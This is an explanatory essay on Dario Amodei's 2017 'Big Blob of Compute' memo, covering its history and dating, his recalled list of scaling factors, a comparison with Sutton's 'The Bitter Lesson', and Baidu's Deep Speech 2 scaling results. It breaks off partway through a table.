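# The "Big Blob of Compute": Dario Amodei's 2017 list of what makes AI systems improve

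## What the document is and the terms needed to read it

"The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" is an essay about what makes AI systems improve. "Compute" means the arithmetic that goes into training a system. Dario Amodei wrote the essay in 2017 for his colleagues at OpenAI, then a small non-profit research laboratory. He argued that progress comes mostly from making systems bigger and training them on more data for longer, and that clever new methods matter much less than researchers like to think. Amodei later led the work on OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. He left at the end of 2020 and co-founded Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, in early 2021. He now runs Anthropic.

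OpenAI never published the document. The technology journalist Kevin Roose obtained a copy and published the first ten pages in his newsletter in early October 2026, the day before his book *The AGI Chronicles* came out. The full document is 26 pages long, according to *Cuộc đối đầu lớn nhất trong giới AI*, a summary of the book by the Vietnamese outlet Znews. Roose left out the rest because he considered it too dense and technical, and he describes it as mainly Amodei telling other AI safety researchers why their approaches are wrong.

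Amodei made the same argument about safety as about ability, though the title suggests a purely technical memo. Some of the researchers he had in mind worked at or near MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's AI safety institute, and wanted elaborate protocols to keep a system under control. According to Roose, Amodei saw this as micromanagement and thought it better to get the high-level conditions of training right and let the model learn what was safe.

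### Training a neural network

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. A model's size is the number of parameters it has. Training is the process of finding good values for the parameters.

Suppose someone wants a program that estimates the price of a flat from its floor area. The simplest formula multiplies the area by a single number, w, which is the only parameter. The data are records of past sales. If w starts at 2, meaning 2,000 euros per square metre, the formula estimates 100,000 euros for a 50-square-metre flat that sold for 150,000, which is 50,000 too low. The objective, or loss function, is the rule that turns such errors into a number to be reduced, called the loss. A common rule is to square the error, which in thousands of euros gives a loss of 50 × 50 = 2,500.

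Raising w to 2.1 changes the estimate to 105,000, reduces the error to 45, and lowers the loss to 2,025. Because this lowered the loss, the program moves w up a little and goes on to the next sale. After enough sales, w settles near the value that fits them best, and the loss stops falling.

A modern network has billions of parameters. The program uses calculus to find how to adjust all of them at once to reduce the loss, makes a small adjustment, and repeats. A language model learns this way from text. Given the passage so far, it outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its loss is high when it gave a low probability to the token that actually followed.

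Each estimate requires some arithmetic and each correction requires more, so total compute grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data processed. Researchers count compute in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers.

The last term is architecture, the shape of the formula, which somebody has to choose before training begins. The formula "area times w" does not include the distance to the nearest station. If prices depend on that distance, no amount of sales records or computing time will bring the loss below a certain level unless somebody changes the formula. This is a difficulty for the view that ideas matter little, because the improvement requires a new idea and cannot come from scale alone.

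### Separate methods for separate problems

In 2017 most AI researchers thought of themselves as toolmakers, Roose writes. They built separate systems for translation, speech recognition, robots and games, each with its own algorithms and data sets. Translation groups worked from pairs of sentences in two languages, and speech groups from recordings with transcripts. Groups that built game-playing programs let them play and rewarded them for winning. This is reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and reward without giving it correct answers to copy. The famous example was DeepMind's AlphaGo, which had beaten the best human players of Go, and OpenAI had a similar project on the video game Dota. In *Dario Amodei*, a 2026 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei recalls that people also worked on reasoning separately from language models.

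By 2017 these fields already had neural networks in common. The networks had taken over speech recognition and translation, and AlphaGo used them too. The groups still differed in nearly everything around the network, and the usual view was that the important discoveries lay there. In *Transcript for Dario Amodei* (2024), Amodei told Lex Fridman that when he entered the field in late 2014, everyone kept telling him that they did not yet have the algorithms they needed.

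Amodei says being an outsider helped him. His first job in AI was to make the best speech recogniser he could at the Chinese company Baidu, with plenty of data and processors. In an earlier interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)* (2023), he contrasted this with the position of a postdoc. He said a postdoc has to come up with something that looks clever and new, and making a system bigger doesn't look clever. Between 2014 and 2017 he tried the same approach on other problems and kept seeing the same pattern. Many colleagues considered robotics a counterexample. Amodei answered that robot data is hard to get, and that the pattern held within the data they had.

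This is Amodei's own recollection of being right early, so it deserves some skepticism, but he does not claim to have been alone. He credits Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, with telling him before the laboratory opened that the models "just want to learn". He thinks Shane Legg of DeepMind may have been the first to really know it. "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton, makes a closely related argument that general methods that exploit more computation keep beating methods that people build from their own knowledge of a problem. Amodei says his own contribution was to formalise such ideas and put them together, which seems about right. A handful of people held the view in 2017, and he wrote it down as a general hypothesis with a list of the factors that matter.

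### A secret that many people had read

For years nearly everything outsiders could learn about the essay came from Amodei's own remarks. He told Patel in 2023 that he had shown it to only a few people, and had shown other documents he wrote to almost no one. He said this was inspired a little by Leo Szilard, the physicist who worked out the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in the 1930s, kept it quiet, and assigned a patent to the British Admiralty. Amodei added that the comparison might be self-aggrandising. Later in the conversation he said that he still had not made the essay public and probably should, for historical reasons, since nothing in it would be new to anyone any more.

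Roose, by contrast, writes that the essay became a classic among early OpenAI researchers and has taken on a mythical status in the industry. Znews, following Roose's book, calls it the best known of the long opinion pieces Amodei used to write internally.

"A few people" and "a classic" seem inconsistent, though both could be true at different times. OpenAI was small in 2017. If Amodei gave the essay to a dozen colleagues and they talked about it, the title and thesis could have reached everyone there, and many who joined later, without his handing out many copies. That would fit his habits. According to a report by The Information, which appears in Chinese translation in 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), he used to write memos at OpenAI on a computer with no network connection, then print them for colleagues. The report does not name this essay among them. The phrase had spread outside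 OpenAI by 2023, when Patel opened an interview with Amodei by asking why "big blobs of compute" become intelligent, well before Amodei had mentioned any document.

Other explanations are possible. Amodei was speaking six years later and may have remembered being cautious more clearly than he remembered who had read the essay. Roose spoke to people who remembered the essay, so his account leaves out those it never reached. He asked Amodei, who declined to comment.

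### The date

Everyone who mentions a year says 2017, Amodei included. Fixing the month is harder, because his recollections pull in different directions.

In the 2026 interview he said that when he wrote the essay, GPT-1 "had just come out". Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI published GPT-1, the first model in the GPT series, in June 2018. Taken literally, his remark places the essay in mid-2018. In 2023, when asked whether he had been thinking of an older kind of network at the time, he could not remember whether the transformer paper was out yet, and said it might have appeared just before or just after. The transformer is the architecture used in GPT-1 and almost every large language model since. Google researchers published the paper in June 2017, so this recollection would place the essay around mid-2017, about a year earlier than his 2026 remark does.

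The most likely explanation is that Amodei used "come out" loosely, for results he saw inside the company. He told Fridman that he first saw results from GPT-1 in 2017, and in the 2026 interview he also speaks of Radford "doing GPT-1" that year. This would put the essay in the second half of 2017. But GPT-1 is a transformer, so he would have been writing after the transformer paper, and his 2023 answer treats that order as uncertain. Perhaps he has confused GPT-1 with Radford's earlier language model, which OpenAI published in April 2017 and which used the older kind of network. In that case the essay could date from the spring. Roose, who has the text, describes 2017 as "just before GPT-1" and gives no month.

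How much credit the essay deserves as a forecast depends on when in 2017 Amodei wrote it. If he wrote it before the transformer appeared, he set out general conditions that a later invention happened to meet. If he wrote it after GPT-1 had begun to work, he already had the most important example of what he was describing. The year 2017 is safe to use, but the timing within it is too uncertain to support any argument that relies on the essay predating the transformer or GPT-1.

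### Whether it started the AI race

Roose makes the strongest claim about the essay's influence. He suggests that it "may have started the AI race" because it led OpenAI to test the hypothesis by scaling up its language models, which produced GPT-2 and GPT-3. Several unnamed early OpenAI employees told him that the essay had reshaped their thinking and convinced them that scale mattered more than they had supposed. His only other evidence is that the bigger models came after the essay. He also discloses that he was selling a book that week.

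The employees' testimony is good evidence that the essay changed some minds, but weaker evidence that OpenAI would have acted differently without it. Sutskever, who helped direct OpenAI's research, had held a similar view since before the lab opened. Amodei himself says that the essay was not specifically about language models, and that Radford's GPT-1 convinced him about language because the same model could take on many other tasks with a little further training. His colleagues could all see that result too. He also told Patel that he was still uncertain in 2019, two years after the essay, when he put the chance of scaling leading to something like expert human ability at about even.

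The claim has become more definite in retellings. *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, 龙's Chinese summary of Roose's article in The Atlantic, leaves out the "may have" and states that the essay pushed OpenAI directly towards large language models. The summary relies on Roose's reporting, so it is not independent evidence.

"Race" is also a strong word for something that was already partly under way. DeepMind had been working towards general AI since 2010, and OpenAI's founders set up their laboratory in 2015 partly as a counterweight to it. After 2017, the race changed from a search for the right algorithm to a contest over who could train the largest model, and the essay plausibly helped OpenAI make that change early. It is hard to say how much the essay itself helped, because Amodei also became OpenAI's vice president of research and led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, so he could test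 its ideas himself.

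## What the list says, as quoted and as recalled

Amodei writes in the essay that to produce any intelligent behaviour, one mostly has to provide a "large, minimally structured mass of computational capacity". The mass interacts with a rich environment, and training pushes it towards behaviour that suits the task. Roose quotes Amodei's whole sentence, which is probably the best short statement of the hypothesis.

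"Minimally structured" fits a network whose parameters start as random numbers and whose builder has not assigned one part to grammar and another to arithmetic. Older translation programs contained word-order rules that linguists wrote by hand. The network still has some structure, because somebody has to choose its architecture, and the word "mostly" does not specify how much it leaves out. The hypothesis could be bold or nearly trivial, depending on that amount.

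The sentence also makes a narrower claim than the essay's reputation suggests. It concerns "any given" behaviour and the "task at hand", so someone could accept all of it and still train separate networks for speech and Dota, as long as both used the same recipe. Roose goes further in his own summary, where he says Amodei wanted to replace narrow models with large general-purpose ones. The wording about interacting with an environment also fits a program learning a game, as in OpenAI's Dota project, better than a language model reading text.

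### The snowflake

Amodei explains the idea with snowflakes. A person can make one by filling a chamber with water vapour, setting the conditions and waiting, but would fail if they tried to assemble it from splinters of ice with tweezers. In the passage Roose quotes, Amodei puts an ingredient of training in brackets after each physical condition.

The laws of physics correspond to the training target. Water molecules settle where their energy is low, which forms a six-sided snowflake without anyone specifying where each molecule goes. Similarly, the training program only lowers the loss, and structure forms inside the network as a by-product.

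The raw material corresponds to compute, the size of the chamber to the number of parameters, and the waiting time to the quantity of experience. Temperature, pressure and humidity correspond to "normalization, shape". Normalization means rescaling the signals inside a network so they stay in a workable range. Amodei doesn't define "shape" in the passage, but he probably means the architecture, such as how many layers the network has and how they connect.

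Some of these conditions are amounts, such as vapour, chamber size and time, and more of each helps. Others are settings, such as temperature. A chamber at ten degrees above freezing will never make snow, however large it is or however long it runs. So even in 2017, Amodei was saying that the amounts decide the result once the settings are right, not that size alone is enough.

He adds that the only way to influence a snowflake's form is through these conditions. Experiments with real snow largely support this. In the 1930s the Japanese physicist Ukichiro Nakaya grew snow crystals in a laboratory and found that temperature and humidity determine whether they form plates, needles or branched stars. He could produce stars rather than needles, but had no control over where a particular branch grew. Amodei thought AI researchers were in the same position, and he applied the idea to safety as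 well as ability.

The analogy is weaker in two other ways. A researcher chooses the training target and can choose a bad one, whereas a snowflake grower cannot change the laws of physics. Physicists can also explain why ice forms six-sided crystals, but Amodei told Patel in 2023 that nobody had a satisfying explanation of why scaling works, and he called it almost entirely an empirical fact.

Language has a few very common patterns, such as the usual order of nouns and verbs, and a long tail of rarer ones. Amodei guessed that each tenfold increase in scale might let a model learn more of the tail. He also compared parameters to a bucket and data to water, so that more of one requires more of the other. But he said neither idea explains why the improvement is so smooth. The snowflake gives an intuition for the hypothesis, but the evidence has to come from experiments.

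Amodei had a second intuition from nature. According to Roose, he had noticed that animals with big brains are usually smarter than animals with small ones. He has since lost some faith in this comparison. He told Patel in 2023 that he used to think in biological terms five or six years earlier, around when he wrote the essay. By 2023, models had a hundredth to a thousandth as many parameters as the brain has synapses, yet they needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as a person gets. He called this a mystery and guessed that it would not matter. But it does point to how much a system learns from each example, which no version of his list mentions.

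### The versions side by side

Amodei says the essay lists seven factors, which he recalled for Patel in 2023 and again in 2026. The table compares both recollections with the ingredients in the snowflake passage. That passage is an illustration and may omit items the essay covers elsewhere.

| Ingredient | Snowflake passage, 2017 | Recalled in 2023 | Recalled in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Raw material | Yes | Yes |
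| Parameters | Size of the chamber | Yes | Missing |
| Quantity of data | "Quantity of experience" | Yes | Yes |
| Quality of data | Missing | Yes | Yes, with a broad distribution |
| Length of training | Part of "quantity of experience" | Missing | Yes |
| Objective | Training target | A loss function that is rich and rewards the right thing | An objective that can keep scaling |
| Architecture | "Shape", probably | Symmetries | Missing |
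| Numerical behaviour | Normalization | Conditioning | Two items on normalization or conditioning |
| Forgotten item | | One, similar to symmetries and conditioning | |

The number seven deserves little weight, because Amodei said in 2023 that the list was never meant to be complete and that there could be nine factors or five. He named five factors, which he called the key four: parameters, compute, quantity of data, quality of data and the loss function. He then said there were three more but could remember only two. The forgotten one may well be normalization, since it appears in the 2017 passage and again in 2026. If so, the two recollections together give nine factors.

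The 2026 version leaves out parameters, but this matters less than it seems because compute depends on parameters and data together. Anyone who knows the compute, the size of the data set and the number of times the network went through it can work out roughly how large the network is. For example, if a laboratory doubles its compute and keeps the text and the number of passes the same, it must be training a network about twice as large. Amodei named different quantities each time, but they came from the same small set of related quantities.

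Length of training has a similar explanation. A program that learns by playing a game produces its own data, so playing for longer means getting more data, and "quantity of experience" covers both. A network learning from text can train for longer without new data by going through the same books again.

The omission of symmetries matters more. A symmetry here is a change to the input that should not affect what the network recognises. A cat is still a cat wherever it appears in a photograph, and a network with this symmetry built in does not have to learn about cats separately for every position. Amodei told Patel in 2023 that an architecture without the right symmetries fails or is very inefficient. The 2026 version leaves symmetries out, and nothing else in it implies them.

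The omitted item was the only one plainly about how to design a network. Amodei may have left it out because he was speaking from memory ("I think I listed seven of them") and because architecture no longer felt like an open question, since nearly every leading language model by then used some form of transformer. Still, a reader who knows only the 2026 version will think he left less room for clever design than he did.

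The description of the objective also changes between versions. In 2023 Amodei stressed that it must reward the right thing, and in 2026 that it must scale. An objective can meet one of these requirements and fail the other. A panel of experts who grade every answer might reward the right thing, but nobody could hire enough of them to grade billions of answers. Counting the words a model writes would scale easily, but it would reward length rather than usefulness.

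Amodei may remember parts of the list as better than what he wrote. In the 2026 interview he stressed breadth of data, and in his next answer he described watching models begin to generalise when OpenAI moved from the narrow text used to train GPT-1 to the broader text used for GPT-2, which happened after he wrote the essay. He may have had breadth in mind in 2017, as the "rich environment" of the quoted thesis suggests, but he may also have learned its importance later and then remembered it as part of the list.

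In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks Amodei has not rewritten the history of his views. The 2017 wording supports this for the training target, compute, parameters, normalization and quantity of experience, but for data quality and symmetries the support is mostly Amodei's memory. Mowshowitz also assumes that the seven factors are what matter for raw capability. That seems the safest way to read the list, because Amodei told Patel in 2023 that good values are not guaranteed to emerge with scale.

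### Is it the same as "The Bitter Lesson"?

In 2026 Amodei told Patel that Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) makes basically the same hypothesis. He is right on the main point, since Sutton argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation have beaten the alternatives by a large margin. The essay's main examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, according to *Rich Sutton*, notes on the essay by the software researcher Andy Matuschak.

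Sutton writes that researchers want an improvement that makes a difference within the life of a project, so they build in what people already know about the problem. The lesson is bitter because computation gets much cheaper over a slightly longer period, and a general method then overtakes their work. Amodei's complaint about tweezers makes the same point.

Sutton and Amodei give different accounts of where the computation comes from. In Sutton's account, it becomes available on its own because the cost of computing keeps falling exponentially. If the cost halves every two years, a fixed budget buys about 1.4 times as much computation each year. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that the compute behind leading language models grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of about 3.2. Costs halving every two years would explain less than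 a third of this growth on a logarithmic scale, and most of the rest has to come from spending more. Sutton's essay advises researchers on which methods will last, while Amodei's list works equally well as an argument for raising money and buying processors.

They also disagree about search, which means examining many possible moves or answers before choosing one. In his notes on Sutton's essay, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen names search and learning as the two methods that keep winning. Amodei's list is about training and doesn't include search. AlphaGo learned from a large number of games and also searched, looking ahead through possible continuations before each move in a match. Amodei could count this search as more compute, but his list covers how to make a network and doesn't specify how to use it afterwards.

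Sutton and Amodei differ most sharply over symmetries. *The bitter lesson of AI research*, a page of notes, reproduces a passage in which Sutton warns against building in simple ideas about space, objects or symmetries. He says researchers should build in only the general methods that can discover such things. In 2023, Amodei included the right symmetries in his list of what an architecture needs.

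Amodei and Sutton disagree mostly about degree, though they seem to contradict each other outright. In his essay, Sutton accepts convolution, which lets a vision network treat all positions in an image alike, as one of the few built-in notions that successful networks still use. Both men would presumably allow building in a fact about all images and reject a hand-written rule that cats have pointed ears. Neither says exactly where he would draw the line.

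Sutton has since become sceptical of language models, so someone can accept the general lesson without endorsing the systems Amodei went on to build.

### A strong reading and a weak one

Amodei told Patel in 2026 that all the cleverness, techniques and new methods don't matter very much, and that only a few things do. On a strong reading, this means the listed items are sufficient and methods add almost nothing. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a long essay about GPT-3 by the independent writer Gwern, describes a view of this kind, in which intelligence is just simple units and learning algorithms applied to diverse experience on an enormous scale. If that is right, someone with the networks of 2017 and enough data and processors could have matched today's models without further inventions, though it might have cost more.

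Patel put almost this case to Amodei in 2023, saying that the essay was presumably about LSTMs and that scaling those would not have led to Claude 2, then Anthropic's newest model. An LSTM is a recurrent network, an older kind that reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. Amodei replied that an LSTM closes the network off from the distant past, and that the blob doesn't work if someone "artificially" closes things off. Patel then suggested that new methods only remove hindrances in older designs and don't make the blob more powerful. Amodei said that this was a little how he thought about it.

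On the weak reading, methods matter little unless they remove an obstruction. In 2026 Amodei used a similar image when he said that good numerical behaviour lets the compute flow in a "laminar" way, meaning smoothly.

The list supports the weak reading, because some of its items are problems that people solved by inventing methods. Amodei's example for conditioning is Adam, a procedure for adjusting parameters that gives each one its own step size. He says it works better than the plain procedure, which uses one step size for all. Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba invented Adam in 2014. A defender of the strong reading has to say that methods hardly matter apart from the ones already on the list, which is a large exception.

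So the weak reading fits Amodei's detailed statements better, while the strong reading fits his slogans. Even the weak reading implies a definite prediction. When Patel asked whether another invention as important as the transformer might be coming, Amodei thought it possible but expected it only to speed up progress, and probably not by much. He evidently believed in 2023 that the worst obstructions were already gone.

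### When every invention removes an obstruction

The weak reading also has a problem. Suppose somebody improves the flat-price formula by adding the distance to the nearest station. We can describe the same facts as a person having a new idea about what determines prices, or as the new formula letting through information about location that the old one blocked.

Anyone can describe an invention that works as removing an obstruction. The transformer removed a barrier to using distant text, and AlphaGo's search removed a barrier to looking ahead. If a hand-written rule about French verbs had permanently improved translation, someone could say that the earlier system had blocked the flow of grammar. If these descriptions count, the weak reading rules out nothing, because "methods matter only when they remove an obstruction" then means "methods matter only when they help".

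Amodei comes close to conceding the point. He told Patel that compute is "being blocked in various ways" that people don't understand until they need to free it up. If people can't see an obstruction until someone has removed it, no result could show that there wasn't one. Amodei said in 2026 that he had seen little that was inconsistent with the hypothesis, but it is unclear what result would be.

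The list can also be used to explain failures. In 2023 Patel asked Amodei how he would explain it if scaling stopped working before models reached human ability. Amodei mentioned running out of data, running out of compute and having the wrong architecture. If bigger models failed under every architecture, he would blame the loss function. In a computer program, a few rare tokens may decide whether the code works, while the loss depends mostly on the many ordinary ones, so the important signal could be lost. These suggestions are sensible, but each is already an item on the list, so on this account a failure would never show that the list was missing something.

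In the same answer, Amodei said it was very unlikely that scaling would simply stop, a forecast that readers can check. But checking it only shows whether bigger models kept improving, not whether new methods contributed a tenth of the progress or half of it.

The weak reading becomes testable if someone can point to the obstruction beforehand. With the flats, one could map the formula's errors before anyone changes it and see that it always underestimates flats near stations. With a recurrent network, one could check whether its predictions improve with longer passages. If they stop improving after a certain length even though the earlier text contains useful information, the network has a measurable obstruction.

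Another test is how widely the remedy works. Obstructions in Amodei's sense concern how information and numbers move through a network, so removing one should help with many different tasks. A rule about French verbs helps only with French, and it is the kind of hand-placed knowledge about one subject that the tweezers stand for.

### Multipliers, slopes and ceilings

A more precise approach is to measure what a method is worth at different scales. Researchers often describe the loss of a family of models with a formula like this one:

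loss = E + A / C^b

C is the compute. E is the level below which the loss will not fall, however much compute one adds, so it limits performance. A sets how far above E the curve starts, and b is the slope, or how quickly that gap shrinks as compute grows.

A new method can change any of these numbers. If it changes only A, it gives a fixed compute multiplier. A multiplier of 10 means that, at any scale, the new method achieves what the old one achieves with ten times the compute. If the method changes b, the multiplier grows with scale. If it lowers E, the new method eventually reaches results that the old one cannot match with any amount of compute.

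An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose an old method's loss can never fall below 3. With 1 unit of compute its loss is 11, which is 8 above that limit, and this gap halves each time compute grows tenfold. The loss is therefore 7 with 10 units and 5 with 100. The table compares three possible improvements by how much compute the old method would need to match each of them. The first gives a fixed multiplier of 10. The second starts at the same loss as the old method, but its gap shrinks to a quarter with every tenfold increase in compute. The third keeps the old gaps and lowers the limit from 3 to 2.

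| Compute spent on the new method | Needed to match a fixed multiplier | Needed to match a steeper slope | Needed to match a higher ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 26 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | No amount is enough |

A small fixed multiplier supports the strong reading, because a laboratory could have reached the same result with somewhat more compute. A steeper slope counts against it, because the method becomes more valuable the more a laboratory scales, so scale cannot easily replace it. A higher ceiling refutes the strong reading in that case. The weak reading is compatible with both a steeper slope and a higher ceiling, provided that someone could have identified the obstruction independently and the remedy is a general one.

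On this test, Amodei has given up the strong reading for the most important case. He told Patel in 2023 that with an LSTM or another recurrent network "the slope would be different". He was unsure whether the ceiling would be different too, since such a network might still reach the same level eventually.

Sutton's lesson fits the same terms. Hand-built knowledge helps at small scale, but general methods then overtake it because they have a better slope or a better ceiling. It would count against the weak reading if a system with a great deal of hand-built knowledge about one subject kept or extended its lead over a general system as both grew by factors of a thousand.

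Fixed multipliers can still have a large combined effect. Two methods that each save a factor of three will together save a factor of nine, if they don't interfere. Aschenbrenner estimated in 2024 that improvements in algorithms contributed about half an order of magnitude a year, the same as the growth in compute. Over four years, each would contribute a factor of about 100.

He counted "unhobbling" separately. This was his term for the gains from turning a chatbot into an agent that can carry out tasks, and it resembles removing an obstruction. His figures are rough trend lines that he used to forecast future AI. But if they are even approximately right, methods contributed as much as compute, and "doesn't matter very much" is wrong even if no single method ever changed the slope.

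The choice of measurement can mislead. Amodei told Patel that the average loss is sometimes predictable to several significant figures, while particular abilities, such as arithmetic, can appear abruptly. The probability that a model gives to the right sum may climb from one in a million to one in a thousand long before the model gets any sums right. On a test that counts only correct answers, the score stays at zero and then jumps. A new method that is introduced at that moment will look like a breakthrough, even though the probability of the right answer was already rising steadily and the loss was falling steadily.

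Comparing methods at one size is also not enough. At 100 units of compute, the fixed multiplier and the higher ceiling in the table both save a factor of exactly ten, and the steeper slope saves the same factor at 10 units. Someone who ran only those experiments would report three identical improvements. To tell them apart, researchers have to train both the old and new methods at several sizes, over a wide range of compute, and tune the old one as carefully as the new.

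## Speech recognition at Baidu, where the idea began

Roose lists a speech recogniser that Amodei worked on at Baidu among the experiments behind the 2017 essay. Amodei, who had a background in biology, joined Baidu's Silicon Valley laboratory in November 2014. Kantrowitz (2025), in *The Making of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, reports that Baidu had given the researcher Andrew Ng $100 million for AI, and that Ng's team did not know what to do with a biologist's application. Greg Diamos, an early member of the team, read code that Amodei had written at Stanford and encouraged the others to hire him.

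Amodei told Patel that he tried the simplest experiments and was "just fiddling with some dials". He added layers to the network, trained it for longer, and checked how long it took to overfit, which means memorising its training examples instead of learning patterns that apply to new ones. He also tried adding new recordings and repeating each one fewer times. He saw very consistent patterns. But he told Fridman that he "didn't measure things precisely in those days", and that he and his colleagues had only an informal sense that more data, compute and training gave better results. The size of the gains can be found in what the team published.

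### The task and the error rate

*Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) describes a system that turns recordings of English or Mandarin into text. The paper lists its 34 authors alphabetically, which is why Amodei's name comes first.

Older speech recognisers were chains of separately built parts, such as a model of speech sounds and a pronunciation dictionary. Deep Speech 2 replaces most of the chain with one recurrent network. The network receives a chart of the sound's energy at each pitch in each short slice of time. For every slice, it outputs a probability for each letter, for a space, and for a blank that means "no new letter here".

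The training data pair each recording with its transcript, but they do not show when the speaker pronounced each letter. A slow speaker may spread the word "cat" over many more slices than a fast one. The loss function therefore adds up the probabilities of every way to lay out the letters c, a and t across the slices, and training raises that total. Nobody has to mark the timing by hand. A separate model of word sequences then helps choose between transcripts that sound alike.

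The team measured English results by word error rate, which is the number of words the system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. If the speaker says "the cat sat on the mat" and the system writes "the cat sat on a mat", the rate is one in six, or 17%.

### What more speech and more parameters bought

To measure the effect of data, the team trained a network of 68 million parameters on random samples of its English recordings. It tested each version on ordinary recordings, mostly of people reading aloud, and on much noisier ones.

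| Hours of training speech | Word error rate, ordinary recordings | Word error rate, noisy recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 29.23% | 50.97% |
| 1,200 | 13.80% | 22.99% |
| 2,400 | 11.65% | 20.41% |
| 6,000 | 9.51% | 15.90% |
| 12,000 | 8.46% | 13.59% |

Amodei and colleagues describe this as a power law, in which the error falls by about 40% with every tenfold increase in data. A power law requires the same percentage fall each time, and the results don't quite fit this. On ordinary recordings, the error fell by 53% with the first tenfold increase and 39% with the second. On noisy recordings, it fell by 55% and then 41%.

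A curve with a lower limit fits the ordinary recordings better. It assumes that the error can never fall below 5.6% and that the gap above that limit shrinks by 65% with each tenfold increase in data. When these two numbers are calculated from three rows of the table, the curve gives 11.6% for 2,400 hours and 9.5% for 6,000, almost exactly what the team measured. For 120,000 hours, the 40% rule predicts an error of 5.1%, while the curve with a limit predicts 6.6%. Five measurements are too few to show which is right, and the curve with a limit fits the noisy recordings less closely.

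The team kept the network the same size throughout this experiment, which probably caused part of the limit. Larger networks did better on the full data. With one design, increasing the network from 18 million to 100 million parameters cut the error on ordinary recordings from 10.59% to 7.78%, and on noisy ones from 21.38% to 14.17%. Amodei told Kantrowitz that the work had a big impact on him because he saw "very smooth trends".

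Scale also seems to have erased the advantage of adding gates that learn what to remember. With 38 million parameters and seven recurrent layers, a gated network had an error rate of 8.19%, against 9.52% for a simple recurrent network. With 100 million parameters, the gated network's error rate was 7.78% and the simple network's was 7.73%. However, the larger simple network had more layers than the gated one, so the second comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gates.

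But parameter count alone was a poor guide to performance. To keep the large networks fast and fit them in memory, the team had them process the audio in coarser steps and output letters in pairs. A gated network with only 38 million parameters, finer steps and more recurrent layers scored 7.79%, level with the gated network of 100 million.

The team also suspected that the variety of speakers, background noise and microphones mattered as much as the number of hours, but it had no labels to test this. Two years before Amodei wrote the essay, then, his team was already considering breadth of data, which he stressed when he recalled his list in 2026.

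### The methods that made depth pay

In the same paper, the team tested batch normalization, which normalizes signals using their average and spread over a batch of training examples. They compared networks with and without it at four depths, all with 38 million parameters.

| Recurrent layers | Word error rate without batch normalization | Word error rate with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.55% | 14.40% |
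| 3 | 11.61% | 10.56% |
| 5 | 10.77% | 9.78% |
| 7 | 10.83% | 9.52% |

Without normalization, going from five to seven layers made the network slightly worse. A researcher who varied only the number of layers would have concluded that adding more had stopped helping. The error on the training recordings also rose, from 8.59% to 8.76%, which rules out overfitting as the cause. The training procedure was failing to make use of the extra layers. Someone could have found this obstruction before a remedy existed, as the weak reading of Amodei's hypothesis requires.

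The team called its second method SortaGrad. Long recordings tend to produce larger corrections to the parameters, which the team suspected could destabilize the network early in training. So on the first pass through the data it presented the recordings from shortest to longest, and on later passes it used a random order. In the seven-layer network without normalization, this lowered the error from 11.96% to 10.83%. With normalization it helped much less, from 9.78% to 9.52%, because the two methods partly substitute for each other. Together they cut the error by a fifth. By the 40% rule, the team would have needed almost three times as much speech to get the same gain from data alone.

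Another large gain, on noisy speech, came from building a symmetry into the network. The basic network slid its pattern detectors along the time axis, so it could recognise a sound whenever it occurred. The team let the detectors slide along the pitch axis too, because the same sound sits at different pitches in different voices. Three layers of this kind cut the error on noisy recordings from 19.36% to 14.74%. By the same rule, matching that gain with data alone would take more than three times as much data. The team found it by using their knowledge of voices.

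The finished system cut the error rate on a varied internal test by 43%, from 24.0% for its predecessor, Deep Speech 1, to 13.6%. The team had trained the older system on just over 7,000 hours of speech and the new one on about 12,000. Under the 40% rule, that much extra data would cut the error by only about 11%. The rest of the improvement came from bigger and deeper networks and from the methods that made it possible to train them.

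Deep Speech 2 is evidence that scale works when combined with good conditioning, but it gives little support to the idea that scale works without cleverness. Kantrowitz's summary of the lesson of the scaling laws, "no novel methods needed", is too strong for this paper. Diamos, a co-author, gave a more balanced account to AIwire (2016), crediting the fast progress of the time to massive data sets and the discovery of how to train very deep networks effectively.

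Compute also helped the team find the methods. The team wrote its own software to spread training over 8 or 16 processors, so a run took three to five days instead of three to six weeks. It used the time saved to try more designs.

Sutskever's remark that the models "just want to learn" struck Amodei like a Zen koan, he told Patel, and convinced him that what he had seen in speech was general. He explained it mostly in terms of obstacles. You get them out of the way, give the models good data and enough space, and don't "condition them badly numerically". The lack of normalization was one such obstacle for the seven-layer network, which couldn't learn without it.

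### Baidu measures the curves

In December 2017 a Baidu group that again included Diamos published the careful measurements that Amodei says he had not made. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang et al., 2017) covered translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In each domain the group drew training samples, each about twice the size of the last, up to a few hundred or a thousand times the smallest. For each sample they searched for the network size that did best and recorded that network's error on examples it had not seen. The experiments took roughly 50 years of processor time.

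In all four domains, once the samples were large enough, the error followed this formula:

error = α × m^β

Here m is the number of training examples, α sets how high the curve starts, and the negative exponent β gives the slope. Earlier theory had mostly predicted slopes of −0.5 or −1, but the measured slopes were much shallower. The last two columns are calculated from the slopes.

| Domain and error measure | Slope (β) | Fall in error from ten times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
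|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, wrong characters | −0.299 | 50% | 10 times |
| Images, wrong labels | −0.309 | 51% | 9 times |
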